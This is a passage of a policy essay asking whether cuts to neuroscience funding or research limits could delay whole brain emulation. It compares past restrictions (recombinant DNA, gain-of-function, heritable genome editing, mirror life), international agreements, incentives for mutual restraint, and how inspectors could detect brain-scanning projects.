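Congress has recently cut funding for the BRAIN Initiative for reasons that have nothing to do with emulation. It funds the programme through a base amount that it sets each year and a series of annual payments that it scheduled in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. In 2023 the scheduled payment rose by $298 million, and Congress cut the base by $238 million. When the scheduled payment fell the next year, Congress did not restore the base.

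| Fiscal year | Base (millions) | Cures Act (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 | $152 | $620 |
| 2023 | $230 | $450 | $680 |
| 2024 | $230 | $172 | $402 |
| 2025 | $230 | $91 | $321 |
| 2026 | $234 | $195 | $429 |
| 2027, if the base stays level | $234 | $0 | $234 |

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* calculated the 2026 figure while the bill was pending. Skinner, reporting on the final budget, confirms the $4 million rise in the base. From 2024 to 2026, the programme received about $700 million less in total than it would have at its 2022 level.

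The Cures Act payments to the BRAIN Initiative ended with fiscal year 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have requested $468 million for 2027, which would restore base funding to its 2022 level. If Congress leaves base funding unchanged, the initiative's budget will be about a third of its 2023 peak.

Connectomics has had some protection from these cuts. NIH named BRAIN CONNECTS and the cell atlas network among the large projects for which it wants to build "a sustainable future". Major results kept appearing, including the fly connectome in 2024, the MICrONS papers in 2025 and the male fly's nervous system in 2026. But the teams behind these maps had collected much of their data before the cuts, so their success is only weak evidence that money doesn't matter.

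Neuroscience more generally shows some signs of harm. The Transmitter reports that the 2025 cut coincided with cancelled federal grants and unusually slow payment of promised funds. Researchers also worried about an NIH policy of paying for some grants several years in advance. If an agency pays the whole cost of a five-year grant in its first year, the same annual budget can start only a fifth as many grants. This would hurt new applicants most, while teams with existing awards would carry on.

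Nobody appears to have published a count of the connectomics projects that stopped, shrank or moved abroad because of the cuts. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because disruption elsewhere at NIH and rapid improvement in tracing software happened at the same time. In a few years, someone could repeat Furman and colleagues' method, comparing American and foreign papers that build on the main connectomes with papers in a field that depends less on the BRAIN Initiative. For now, the cuts mainly show that an agency under pressure may protect its largest mapping projects. Someone who wanted to slow emulation would therefore achieve little by cutting the total budget without specifying which projects to cut.

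### Private money on a different scale

Flourish, the company searching for the brain's core algorithm, raised its $500 million in June 2026. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who had led neural interface work at Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The other backers included Alphabet's investment arm GV.

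Flourish wants to use the algorithm in AI systems that learn continuously and consume far less energy than today's. Reardon is aiming for a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less, according to the Latvian news report *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (bb.lv, 2026), which names connectomics as part of the company's approach. The company plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. The laboratory's subjects will include cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of the cortex.

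Flourish's $500 million must cover AI research, computing and staff over several years, as well as brain mapping. The total is nearly 17 times a year's spending on BRAIN CONNECTS and more than the BRAIN Initiative's entire budget for 2026, but these comparisons exaggerate the company's role in brain mapping. Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. If it spread the money evenly over that time and spent a tenth on connectomics, it would have $10 million a year for mapping, a third of what BRAIN CONNECTS has. It has not published a budget, so the share for connectomics could be much higher or lower.

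Flourish's finances show that withholding public money might matter little to a project of this kind. After 2001, even Harvard needed several years to raise private money and build separate facilities, whereas Bezos committed his first $50 million to Flourish after a short Zoom presentation and has said he would give more if the founders asked. Flourish has no results yet, and investors may have misjudged it.

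Flourish intends to use what it learns about the cortex in AI products, which is especially awkward for the essayist who opposes emulation research. Withholding public money would not stop Flourish's work, but it might stop the mapping of the hypothalamus and brainstem that Byrnes wants, since few investors have a reason to pay for it.

### What public funders can still stop

Public funders have the most influence over resources that many people use but nobody can easily sell, such as brain maps. A company has little reason to pay for a complete map and then give it to its competitors. Google publishes maps, but usually with partners who have public or charitable funding. If NIH stopped funding this work, some of the mapping might continue in private, but the results would be less likely to reach other laboratories or companies such as Eon.

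Public funders also pay for infrastructure. The NIH grant to Lichtman's team will pay for a cloud service that lets laboratories without large computers or specialist staff align and trace their own images. NSF funds Bock's effort to open fast electron microscopy to outsiders. Without such services, mapping would remain limited to a few well-equipped groups, which would slow progress but also leave inspectors with fewer groups to monitor.

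Training may be the most effective funding to cut, though this option is rarely discussed. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that takes part in BRAIN CONNECTS, reports that more than 250 students passed through seven rounds of its training programme, which it planned to extend under the new grants. That is a large number for such a small field. If public funders stopped paying for students, companies could recruit the existing experts but would struggle to replace them. The effect would take years to appear, and medicine would also lose the people who would have been trained.

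Public funders cannot stop someone from using existing maps, software and methods. They also have little power to prevent a mouse connectome, since one determined billionaire or foundation could pay for it. But only governments and the very largest companies could afford a human connectome, even at the optimistic price of $100 billion, so a refusal by the main governments would remove most of the possible buyers. That influence would shrink as the price fell, and work on mice is one of the main things that would lower the price.

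## What earlier restrictions on science achieved

The American limits on stem cell research applied only to federal funding. Some other restrictions on biology have relied on scientists' promises or on criminal law. In 1974 biologists paused some of their experiments with recombinant DNA. The US government has twice stopped paying for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Many countries forbid heritable human genome editing, but a Chinese scientist did it in 2018. The most recent case, mirror life, is the most similar to emulation, because nobody can make it yet and scientists disagree about which of the research leading to it should stop.

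### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. By 1974 biologists had joined frog DNA to a ring of bacterial DNA, and the combination copied itself inside *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people.

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of leading molecular biologists at MIT. In July they published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues to pause some experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers. The pause covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Nobody could enforce it, and many scientists protested. Everyone still observed it, according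 to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the better sealed the laboratory had to be, and for some experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976.

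The guidelines lasted far longer than the pause. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding, and must report serious accidents and violations within 30 days (NIH, 2026). In one breach, in 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and had to repeat the work. NIH began relaxing the rules a few years after issuing them, as the feared accidents did not happen. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes this as the first complete overhaul in nearly 50 years.

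Berg's group asked scientists for very little restraint before the Asilomar conference, which people often cite as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. Scientists gave up a few kinds of experiment for a few months, knowing that the conference would reconsider the question. The conference could let them resume because the danger was that something harmful would escape, and better laboratories reduce that danger. Better laboratories would not help with brain mapping, because nothing harmful can escape from a slice of mouse brain. The nearest equivalent would be to run emulations only on secure computers, which would regulate emulation without delaying it.

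### Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen so that it can do something new, such as spread more easily between mammals. Researchers do this to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but critics fear that an altered strain could start one.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later allowed 10 of them to continue. Prominent scientists had organised on both sides, so the government could not claim to speak for the field. In December 2017 it ended the pause and began reviewing projects case by case. Officials then approved new work by the two laboratories whose bird flu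 experiments had started the controversy.

A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also told agencies to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June, NIH issued instructions for terminating or suspending projects, but the replacement policy missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

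The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It forbids federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist vaccines, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that might produce one of these outcomes but does not carry a substantial risk of doing so needs an independent review. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

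The policy also covers some privately funded research. An institution that takes any federal money for life science must check all its work in the field and report privately funded projects that might qualify. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop the research everywhere. On 17 November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described action on privately funded work as something for officials to explore. A similar rule for connectomics would cover Harvard, but would cover Flourish only if the company accepted federal grants.

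Purely computational research is mostly exempt. A policy on brain mapping that copied this exemption would stop the imaging but not work on segmentation software or brain models.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new policy regulates research by its likely consequences, whereas earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens. A list is easier to follow but easier to evade, since someone can work on a pathogen that is not on it. A rule about consequences closes that gap by making scientists predict their own results. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad and will hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In neuroscience, a rule about consequences would be broader still. Almost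 any study of how synapses change could contribute to emulation, so researchers would declare either nearly all of their work or none of it.

American policy on this research has changed five times in twelve years, even though the subject is at least as frightening as emulation. Some of the changes came from officials who wanted stricter limits. A restriction meant to last for decades would have to survive many more changes of government.

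### Heritable human genome editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo changes nearly every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the change on to later generations. The editing tool CRISPR made this fairly easy from about 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit convened by American, British and Chinese academies declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the risks were understood and society broadly agreed. They supported continued laboratory research on embryos.

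The agreement relied on rules that differed between countries. A 1997 European treaty already forbade heritable editing in the countries that had ratified it. The US Congress blocked regulators from considering clinical trials of heritable editing. Chinese guidelines also prohibited heritable editing, but no Chinese criminal law specifically addressed it.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, and had forged the ethical approval. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none made them public. In 2019 a third child was born, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

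The breach made the rules stricter. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the practice and none explicitly allowed it. Nobody has confirmed another birth since the third child's, so the ban has probably deterred people who could have tried. But a few American start-ups have raised money to develop heritable editing, which suggests some investors expect the ban to weaken.

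The 2015 agreement on human gene editing restricted only the last step, clinical use, and thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics already had most of the equipment and skills required for it. He Jiankui needed neither a scientific breakthrough nor a large budget to break the agreement. A ban that covered only the running of human emulations would have the same weakness, and a breach might be even harder to contain because emulations would be easy to copy.

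### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things nearly always use only one. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. It would be able to reproduce, but immune systems might not recognise it, and antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might not affect it.

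Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024) that a mirror bacterium could cause catastrophic harm to people, animals and plants. The 38 authors included leading synthetic biologists, and several of them had wanted to create mirror organisms. Their analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

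The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria advised against making even versions with built-in safety features, the solution biologists had adopted at Asilomar. They argued that accidents happen and that nobody could give antibiotics to enough of the natural world to stop the bacteria from spreading (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

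Agreement not to create mirror organisms came quickly. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against doing so after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Members of the group behind the warning write in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist who still aims to create mirror life. The July 2026 policy on pathogens classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal funding for it ended 19 months after the warning.

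Nobody has yet had a strong reason to break the agreement. Mirror organisms are probably 10 to 30 years away, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, so scientists who give up the goal today lose little. American, European and Chinese funders supported mirror-life projects as recently as 2019, so some research did stop, but that research was far from succeeding.

### The dispute over precursors

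Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that making mirror life would take both ingredients and a recipe. The ingredients are mirror versions of all the molecules in a cell, and the recipe is a method for assembling a living cell from separate parts, which nobody can do even with ordinary molecules. Different groups work on each for their own reasons, much as brain mapping and neuron modelling have mostly separate aims.

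The argument has centred on the mirror ribosome. A ribosome builds a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could build mirror proteins. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in China has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, thinks it would greatly speed up drug discovery. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and provoke a milder immune response, so a dose can last longer. Dozens are already in development as possible treatments.

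Zhu opposes a moratorium on such work because he thinks mirror life is too distant. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell has hundreds or thousands of different components. He argues that if dangers this remote justified a moratorium on basic research, precautionary rules would also be justified against all sorts of other dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. He suggests waiting to regulate until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He believes there would still be time then, because building the mirror version would be much harder.

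Oehm wants regulators to draw the line earlier. He told BBC Science Focus that if they drew it "just before the final bad outcome", even a small breach would put the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell.

Zhu's two main claims are in tension. If a mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much faster to produce, it would also shorten the time from his checkpoint to a mirror cell. He expects it to make only small proteins, of up to about 300 amino acids, but a typical bacterial protein is about that long. He bases his estimate of how slow the work is on laboratories that do not yet have the mirror ribosome he hopes to build. He also has a personal stake in the outcome, though so do many people who know enough to judge the question.

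Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist, points out that some short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should still work. A study published in May 2026 argued that mirror microbes would struggle to find food in nature, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*. Other researchers replied that the study may underestimate the risk. *E. coli* can live on several nutrients that have no mirror form, and some bacteria need little more than carbon dioxide and simple minerals. A US National Academies workshop also identified bacteria of this kind as a possible danger.

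Researchers can test some of these claims on mirror molecules without making an organism, for example by measuring how immune cells react to a mirror protein. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Fady works, is funding such experiments. Emulation has no equally safe test for its central risk, because nobody knows how to measure whether a small piece of emulated brain feels anything.

The mirror-life debate suggests two ways to limit precursors to emulation. A regulator who followed Oehm would stop some of the work on linking brain maps to recordings, or on how synapses change, long before anyone could emulate a mammal. One who followed Zhu would wait for a convincing emulation of a small animal before deciding whether to impose limits. Whether waiting is safe depends on how long the later steps take. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist expected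 80 years between the first worm emulation and the first human one, which would be ample time. Schons's dates leave only 10 to 20 years between a mouse emulation and a human one, and djbinder thinks AGI could finish the science in about a year.

Another proposal, for mirror DNA, resembles the volume limits on brain maps. Suppliers could still sell mirror DNA containing a few genes, but the law would forbid them to sell a piece that looked like a large part of a genome. Most medical research on mirror molecules could continue, just as a limit of 1,000 cubic millimetres would allow maps of tissue samples and whole mouse brains.

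But people disagree about whether emulation itself is desirable, as well as about the steps toward it. Oehm says mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Almost nobody would lose anything important if mirror bacteria never existed, but many people would lose something if emulation never arrived, including those who hope to survive as emulations and those who, like Salamon, think emulations could make AI safer.

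### The four cases compared

The table scores each case from 0 to 2 on five features, where 2 means the feature makes a restriction easier to agree on or maintain. The scores are rough judgements, and the features may not matter equally.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | Two kinds of experiment (2) | Three viruses in 2014, seven broad outcomes in 2026 (1) | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo (2) | Organisms are clearly defined, precursors are not (1) |
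| Concrete harm | Plausible infections, none observed (1) | A pandemic from a familiar kind of virus (2) | Injury to particular children (2) | Widespread infection, but disputed (1) |
| Few groups able to do it | A small new field (2) | Specialist laboratories in several countries (1) | Thousands of laboratories and clinics (0) | Nobody yet, but dozens of groups make mirror molecules (1) |
| Good substitutes | Safer experiments (1) | Safer strains, for some questions (1) | Embryo screening, for most couples (2) | Mirror molecules without organisms (2) |
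| Field's leaders asked for it | Yes (2) | Divided (1) | Mostly (2) | Yes, for organisms (2) |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **8** | **7** |

Recombinant DNA and genome editing have the same total score, but scientists kept to the recombinant DNA pause for as long as it was meant to last, while He Jiankui broke the restriction on genome editing within three years. Genome editing scores 0 for the number of groups able to do it. Its high scores on other features could not make up for that, because a single dissenter was enough to break the restriction. Those other features seem to matter more for whether a restriction is adopted at all. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA was also much easier to keep, because it needed to last only seven months.

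Gain-of-function research has the lowest total and the least stable rules. The harm is concrete and many people fear it, so vivid danger does not seem to be enough to keep rules stable when the leading scientists disagree. Four cases are too few to establish any of this firmly.

The four restrictions applied to particular experiments or uses and left general tools available. Biologists kept using recombinant DNA for most purposes in 1974, virologists kept their high-security laboratories, and CRISPR remained available to everyone. Critics of mirror life want to protect research on mirror molecules. A limit on microscopy or neuron classification would instead affect tools and knowledge that most users want for purposes other than brain emulation.

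### Neuroscience by the same features

| Feature | Neuron classification | Connectomics | Microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | No, part of much ordinary brain research (0) | Whole-brain maps are easy to define, smaller ones are not (1) | No, used throughout biology (0) |
| Concrete harm | Several steps away (0) | Several steps away (0) | Several steps away (0) |
| Few groups able to do it | Many laboratories (0) | Few can make large maps, but light-based methods are spreading (1) | Very many laboratories (0) |
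| Good substitutes | Existing catalogues, for some purposes (1) | Small samples, flies and fish (1) | None for fine detail (0) |
| Field's leaders asked for it | No (0) | No, they want more funding (0) | No (0) |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** | **0** |

All three score far below every earlier case. Connectomics scores highest of the three, because it is expensive and a complete map is recognisable. Microscopy scores lowest, because pathologists who use expansion microscopy to diagnose kidney disease would have to give it up to prevent something other people might do with brain tissue decades later.

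Some of these scores could change if the main danger were that research on learning would help AI developers, as the essayist who opposes emulation projects believes. The harm could then come sooner and take fewer steps. But a restriction on that research would still have a broad target, and AI companies could pursue the same ideas without any brain data.

### The best case for restricting neuroscience

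Supporters of restriction would do better to target something much narrower than connectomics as a whole. The most promising option is to ban synapse-level maps of more than a small part of a human brain, while still allowing work on mice, tissue samples and all neuron classification.

By the same scoring, the target would score 2, because an inspector could check the species and the volume. The number of groups would also score 2, since nobody can make a complete human map and only governments and the largest companies could afford to try. Substitutes would score 2, because researchers could still compare samples from patients and map whole mouse brains. The harm would score perhaps 1, since a complete human map is much closer to a human emulation than a mouse map is. Support from within the field would score 0, because nobody prominent in connectomics has asked for a ban. The total is 7,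 the same as for mirror life.

Mirror life offers some support for acting this early. Scientists agreed on a limit without an accident or proof that the danger was real, while the dangerous product was at least a decade away. The American government adopted part of that limit in less than two years. A ban on human brain maps would likewise require scientists to give up little now, but it would face determined opposition once someone had spent billions of dollars preparing a scan.

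The ban's narrowness also limits how long it could delay emulation. Research on mice would still lower the cost of mapping a human brain, and once many groups could afford to make such a map, the ban would be more like the one He Jiankui broke. The ban also wouldn't restrict neural recording or research on synapses, and either may be the real bottleneck.

The greatest obstacle is that the field's leaders do not support a restriction. The warning on mirror life came with a 299-page technical report by people who knew how to do the work, including some who had wanted to do it. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for emulation is mostly about how to achieve it, and the people who know the field best do not agree that delay would help. Sandberg and Eckersley tentatively concluded that emulation would be safer if it came sooner. A study of emulation's dangers comparable to the mirror life report might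 persuade neuroscientists to accept a limit, but it might also support that conclusion.

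## The scientific and political agreement a restriction would need

Before accepting a restriction, neuroscientists would have to believe that emulation is feasible and agree roughly on which research is the bottleneck, because limiting other research would hold back medicine without delaying emulation. They would also have to judge that an early emulation would do more harm than the restriction. Governments would then have to agree with one another, and each would want a way to check that the others were complying.

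### Where neuroscientists disagree

The typical neuroscientist surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues thought that emulating an animal from its preserved brain was more likely to fail than to work, unless researchers also had recordings from that animal.

People who want emulation are divided too. Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire, and its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises talks by some of them. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought scanning every synapse could take under a year and cost less than $100 million.

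Other speakers thought the field was overlooking much of the brain. Renaud Jolivet said that glia, which are non-neuronal cells, make up 80% of the cells in the cortex, and that computational models of them are lacking. Barry Bentley reported that synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons that are active together, which he took as evidence that much of the signalling bypasses synapses. Some of it surely does, but two neurons can also be active together because a third drives both, so the figure doesn't show that a wiring map misses 99% of the signals.

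Participants agreed just as little about bottlenecks. Randal Koene wanted to focus more on working out a model's parameters and less on collecting data. Michael Andregg thought that most estimates of computing needs leave out the traffic between processors. Mitya Chklovskii argued that the usual picture of a neuron is too simple, and that neurons act more like controllers that respond to the effects of their own output. When the participants voted on which project to support, they chose a comparison of scanning methods. These were short talks to an invited group, and Zanichelli and colleagues have since made a stronger case that data is the main barrier, though they don't settle which data matters most in mammals.

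A neuroscientist with such doubts might see a 40% chance that emulation is possible, a 20% chance that mapping is the bottleneck, and a 50% chance that emulation would do more harm than good. By these estimates, a short limit on mapping has about a 4% chance of delaying something harmful (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5), and it would almost certainly hold back some useful research.

No one appears to have surveyed neuroscientists on whether emulation should be delayed. The Oxfordshire meeting started from the opposite idea, that developing emulation sooner might make AI safer. Foresight Institute notes that there was no consensus on whether the neuroscience involved would also speed up AGI.

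How much agreement a restriction needs depends on how much people would have to give up. Biologists gave up the goal of making mirror bacteria while they were still arguing about how dangerous the bacteria would be, because hardly anyone had a use for them. A general limit on connectomics would need scientists to be confident on all three points. A ban on running human emulations would need much less agreement, since a scientist who thinks emulation is impossible gives up nothing by supporting it.

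### What existing agreements cover

Governments have already agreed on some principles for neurotechnology. *Cognitive frontiers*, an overview of neurotechnology governance, describes mostly "soft law", meaning standards that nobody can enforce in court, though a few states have begun to legislate.

The earliest international standard for neurotechnology comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) defines neurotechnology to include both tools that observe or alter a person's nervous system and tools that "emulate the structure and function of the neural systems of natural persons". On a literal reading, this covers a running human emulation. The word "emulate" appears nowhere else in the document, which does not mention brain simulation or connectomics. The OECD's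 *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), written to help governments apply the recommendation, repeats the definition unchanged.

The recommendation protects "personal brain data", which includes data on the structure of an identifiable person's brain. The definition covers only natural persons, so it excludes most of today's brain mapping, such as work on mice. A human connectome fits better. The recommendation calls for consent, security, options for people to amend and delete their data and, where appropriate, agreements that limit who can use it. An emulation would consist largely of such data, so its donor might claim a right to edit or delete it. Even if the emulation were conscious, the recommendation would protect only the donor, not the emulation.

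The recommendation would be a poor basis for arguing that a connectomics laboratory should close. Someone who wanted to delay emulation could cite its ninth principle, which calls for ways to anticipate and prevent harmful long-term uses before anyone deploys a technology. But it also calls on governments "first and foremost" to promote beneficial applications for health, and to support open science by sharing data.

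UNESCO's 2025 recommendation has similar priorities and comes from an organization with more members. It is also non-binding, though UN News (2025) notes that states can base national policies on it. A guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions explains that the recommendation covers neural data, including data on the structure of the nervous system, so it would probably cover a map of the human brain's wiring. According to the guide, the recommendation also promotes neuroscience research and says states should encourage medical neurotechnology with grants and tax incentives. The guide discusses headbands, implants, workplaces and schools, but does not mention emulation or connectomics. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, which further weakens the recommendation as a basis for restriction.

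Chile went further and amended its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity (Diario Oficial, 2021). It also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect, in particular, brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the data its headset had collected from a former senator. The amendment would presumably protect a volunteer whose neurons researchers recorded for an emulation. It is less clear whether the amendment protects a map of a dead person's synapses, which shows structure and no activity. The neural data laws that Colorado and California passed in 2024 have the same gap, because they cover measurements of the nervous system's activity.

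These instruments protect a living person from other people's devices. Even recent calls for a halt have the same aim. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping non-medical brain implants until people properly understand their effects on the mind. The proposed halt has a recognisable target, an exemption for medicine and a condition for ending it. It would be hard to design a restriction on precursor research with any of these.

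### Whose consent it would take

No government appears to have taken a position on delaying emulation, so the reasons in this table are inferences from what each party pays for or has said it wants.

| Party | What it controls | Reason to join | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The largest public funder and most of the companies | Fear of displacement, or of a rival's emulations | Loss of medical research and of its lead |
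| China | A national brain programme and the Fudan group's human-scale model | A chance to slow the country that is ahead | Suspicion that a halt would keep it behind |
| European Union | EBRAINS, and some makers of fast microscopes | It already refuses to fund some research on ethical grounds | Lost research and exports |
| Britain | A large research base, including Wellcome | Influence over the rules | Wellcome's interest in a mouse connectome |
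| Japan | Marmoset maps and powerful computers | Little to lose from a ban on whole human scans | A limit on primates would hit its own programme |
| Google | Leading software for tracing neurons | Avoiding blame for a dangerous technology | Brain mapping is a showcase for its AI |
| Flourish | $500 million of private money | A ban on human emulations need not affect its products | A limit on mapping the cortex would threaten its whole plan |
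| Eon Systems | A fly model and plans for a mouse | Clear rules might reassure investors | It hopes to emulate a human |

The number of countries that would have to agree depends on which connectome the restriction is meant to prevent. Only the United States, China and perhaps a few other rich states could pay for a human connectome at anything like today's prices, so an agreement among them would cover most of the danger for now. A single foundation could pay for a mouse connectome. Preventing that would require the agreement of nearly every country with good microscopes, because researchers could move to any country that stayed out, much as some stem cell scientists found partners abroad.

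Companies' consent matters in practice, even though a treaty does not require their signatures, because they employ many of the people who could judge whether a rule made sense, and they can lobby against it. Flourish and Eon would probably oppose different rules, so a government could expect less resistance if it restricted one part of the field rather than all of it.

### When mutual restraint holds

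Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from emulation or continue. The table shows invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. Neither wants to cheat, because continuing alone is worth 2 and mutual restraint is worth 3. But holding back alone is worth nothing, so each country's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. Let p be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will hold back:

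- A expects 3p from holding back.
- A expects 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, from continuing.

Holding back is better only if p is above one half. If A puts p at 40%, it expects 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from continuing, so it continues. B notices and continues as well. Each ends up with 1, although both wanted the agreement and neither meant to cheat.

Fear of falling behind makes this worse. If holding back alone is worth −2 to A, perhaps because B would gain a military advantage, A needs to be at least 75% sure that B will hold back too, and that much trust is hard to find between rivals.

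The problem changes if continuing alone is worth 4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. A then does better by continuing, whatever B does, so trust can't sustain the agreement, but penalties might. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and the penalty is c, cheating against a partner who holds back is worth 4 − qc on average. This is less than 3 only if qc is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all breaches.

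Which version fits emulation depends on what people believe about it. A government that shares Baum's fear of displacement should see little benefit in going first. One that accepts Salamon's argument that a four-year lead would give emulated researchers thousands of years to think should be very tempted to go first. If djbinder is right that early emulations would be slow and extremely expensive, the temptation would be small and an agreement would be easy to keep, but there would also be less reason to want one.

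A country that continues precursor research, such as mapping mouse brains, gains medical knowledge even if nobody ever emulates a brain. If it publishes the maps, countries that held back get much of the benefit too. Open publication therefore reduces what a country loses by holding back, but it also defeats the restriction's purpose of delaying emulation.

### What an inspector could see

A quick scan of a human brain would be hard to hide. Doing it with electron microscopes would take thousands or tens of thousands of the fastest machines. The German company Zeiss makes the 91-beam models, so export licences could reveal a large order before scanning began. The images would need more storage than almost any other project uses. If the project used improved light microscopes instead, djbinder estimates that building the instruments and processing the tissue in a year would take a peak workforce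 of 1,500 to 4,000 people, comparable to a large factory's.

An organisation willing to scan slowly would be less conspicuous. Djbinder's 16,000 microscopes could fall to 1,600 if the scan took ten years, and twenty sites would then need only 80 each. Even a large programme can stay hidden. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. That treaty had no inspectors, which is a reason to include them in any agreement on emulation, but satellites and spies also failed for years to establish whether the Soviet Union was complying.

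X-ray imaging could shrink the project further. At the Oxfordshire workshop, Logan Collins suggested that a single beamline adapted for expanded tissue could image a human brain in about a year, though at a resolution that might be too coarse to trace neurons. The world has only a few dozen synchrotrons, and most are public facilities that keep records of their users, so inspectors could monitor this method more easily than any other.

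Inspectors would have to catch a project while it was still scanning. The raw images of a human brain take up zettabytes, but the finished map of its neurons and synapses takes up only a few petabytes, which fits on a few hundred ordinary hard drives. Once software has traced the neurons, the owner can delete the images, close the scanning facility and move the drives in a van.

Mouse research would be very hard to detect, because LICONN needs only a common laboratory microscope. djbinder estimates that seven microscopes could image a mouse brain in a year if someone combined LICONN's detail with optics that are 56 times faster. An inspector would see people expanding slices of tissue, as in a laboratory that studies kidneys. Experiments on how synapses change, which may be the real bottleneck, would look like drug testing on cultured cells.

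Analysis and modelling would leave inspectors even less to find. Anyone can download the fly connectome and work on it at home. A human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 powerful processors, but AI companies already run clusters of that size, and a data centre running an emulation would look the same from outside. Inspectors might detect an emulation by monitoring the chips, since djbinder expects brain models to leave the specialised circuits that AI systems use most idle. Owners would have to agree to that monitoring, and a new chip or a new way of writing the model could make the test useless.

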